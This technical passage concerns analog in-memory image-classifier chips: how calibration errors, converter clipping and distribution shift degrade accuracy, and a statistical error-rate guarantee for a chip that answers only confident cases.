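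Ordinary changes in the images, such as a new camera or worse lighting, can cause a milder form of the same problem. An exact correction for a fixed-matrix error works for every image, but a correction for an input-dependent error, such as the wire loss in an array that disconnects idle rows, works only for inputs like those used to calculate it.

Converter ranges have a similar weakness. If a column's outputs follow a bell curve and its ADC covers four standard deviations on each side, about 0.006% of the outputs are clipped. If new images make the outputs 1.5 times as large, the share rises to about 0.8%. Digital networks with fixed ranges have this problem too, but an ADC with few levels leaves less room for a safety margin.

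Centering is safer, because the product is correct whatever average the engineer subtracts. An outdated average makes centering less useful but not wrong.

Yousuf and Lueker-Boden give a statistical guarantee for a chip that answers only when the gap between its two highest scores is large enough, and passes other images to a digital network. They count the mistakes among the chip's answers on 5,000 held-out images, then calculate an upper limit for the true error rate. On average, the chip answered 71% of the images, and the limit was 7.8%, below their target of 10%. The guarantee applies only if later images come from the same source as those 5,000. If the images, the temperature or the stored conductances change, the engineer has to recalculate the limit.

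Yousuf and Lueker-Boden did not measure how much a change in the images would raise the error rate. It can't be determined from Karfakis and Gupta's ImageNet results either, because the test photographs come from the same collection as the training images. Researchers could test this directly by calibrating a chip on ordinary photographs, then running blurred, darkened or noisy versions through both the chip and the digital network. If the chip lost more accuracy than the digital network, the difference would be due to relying on the old calibration.
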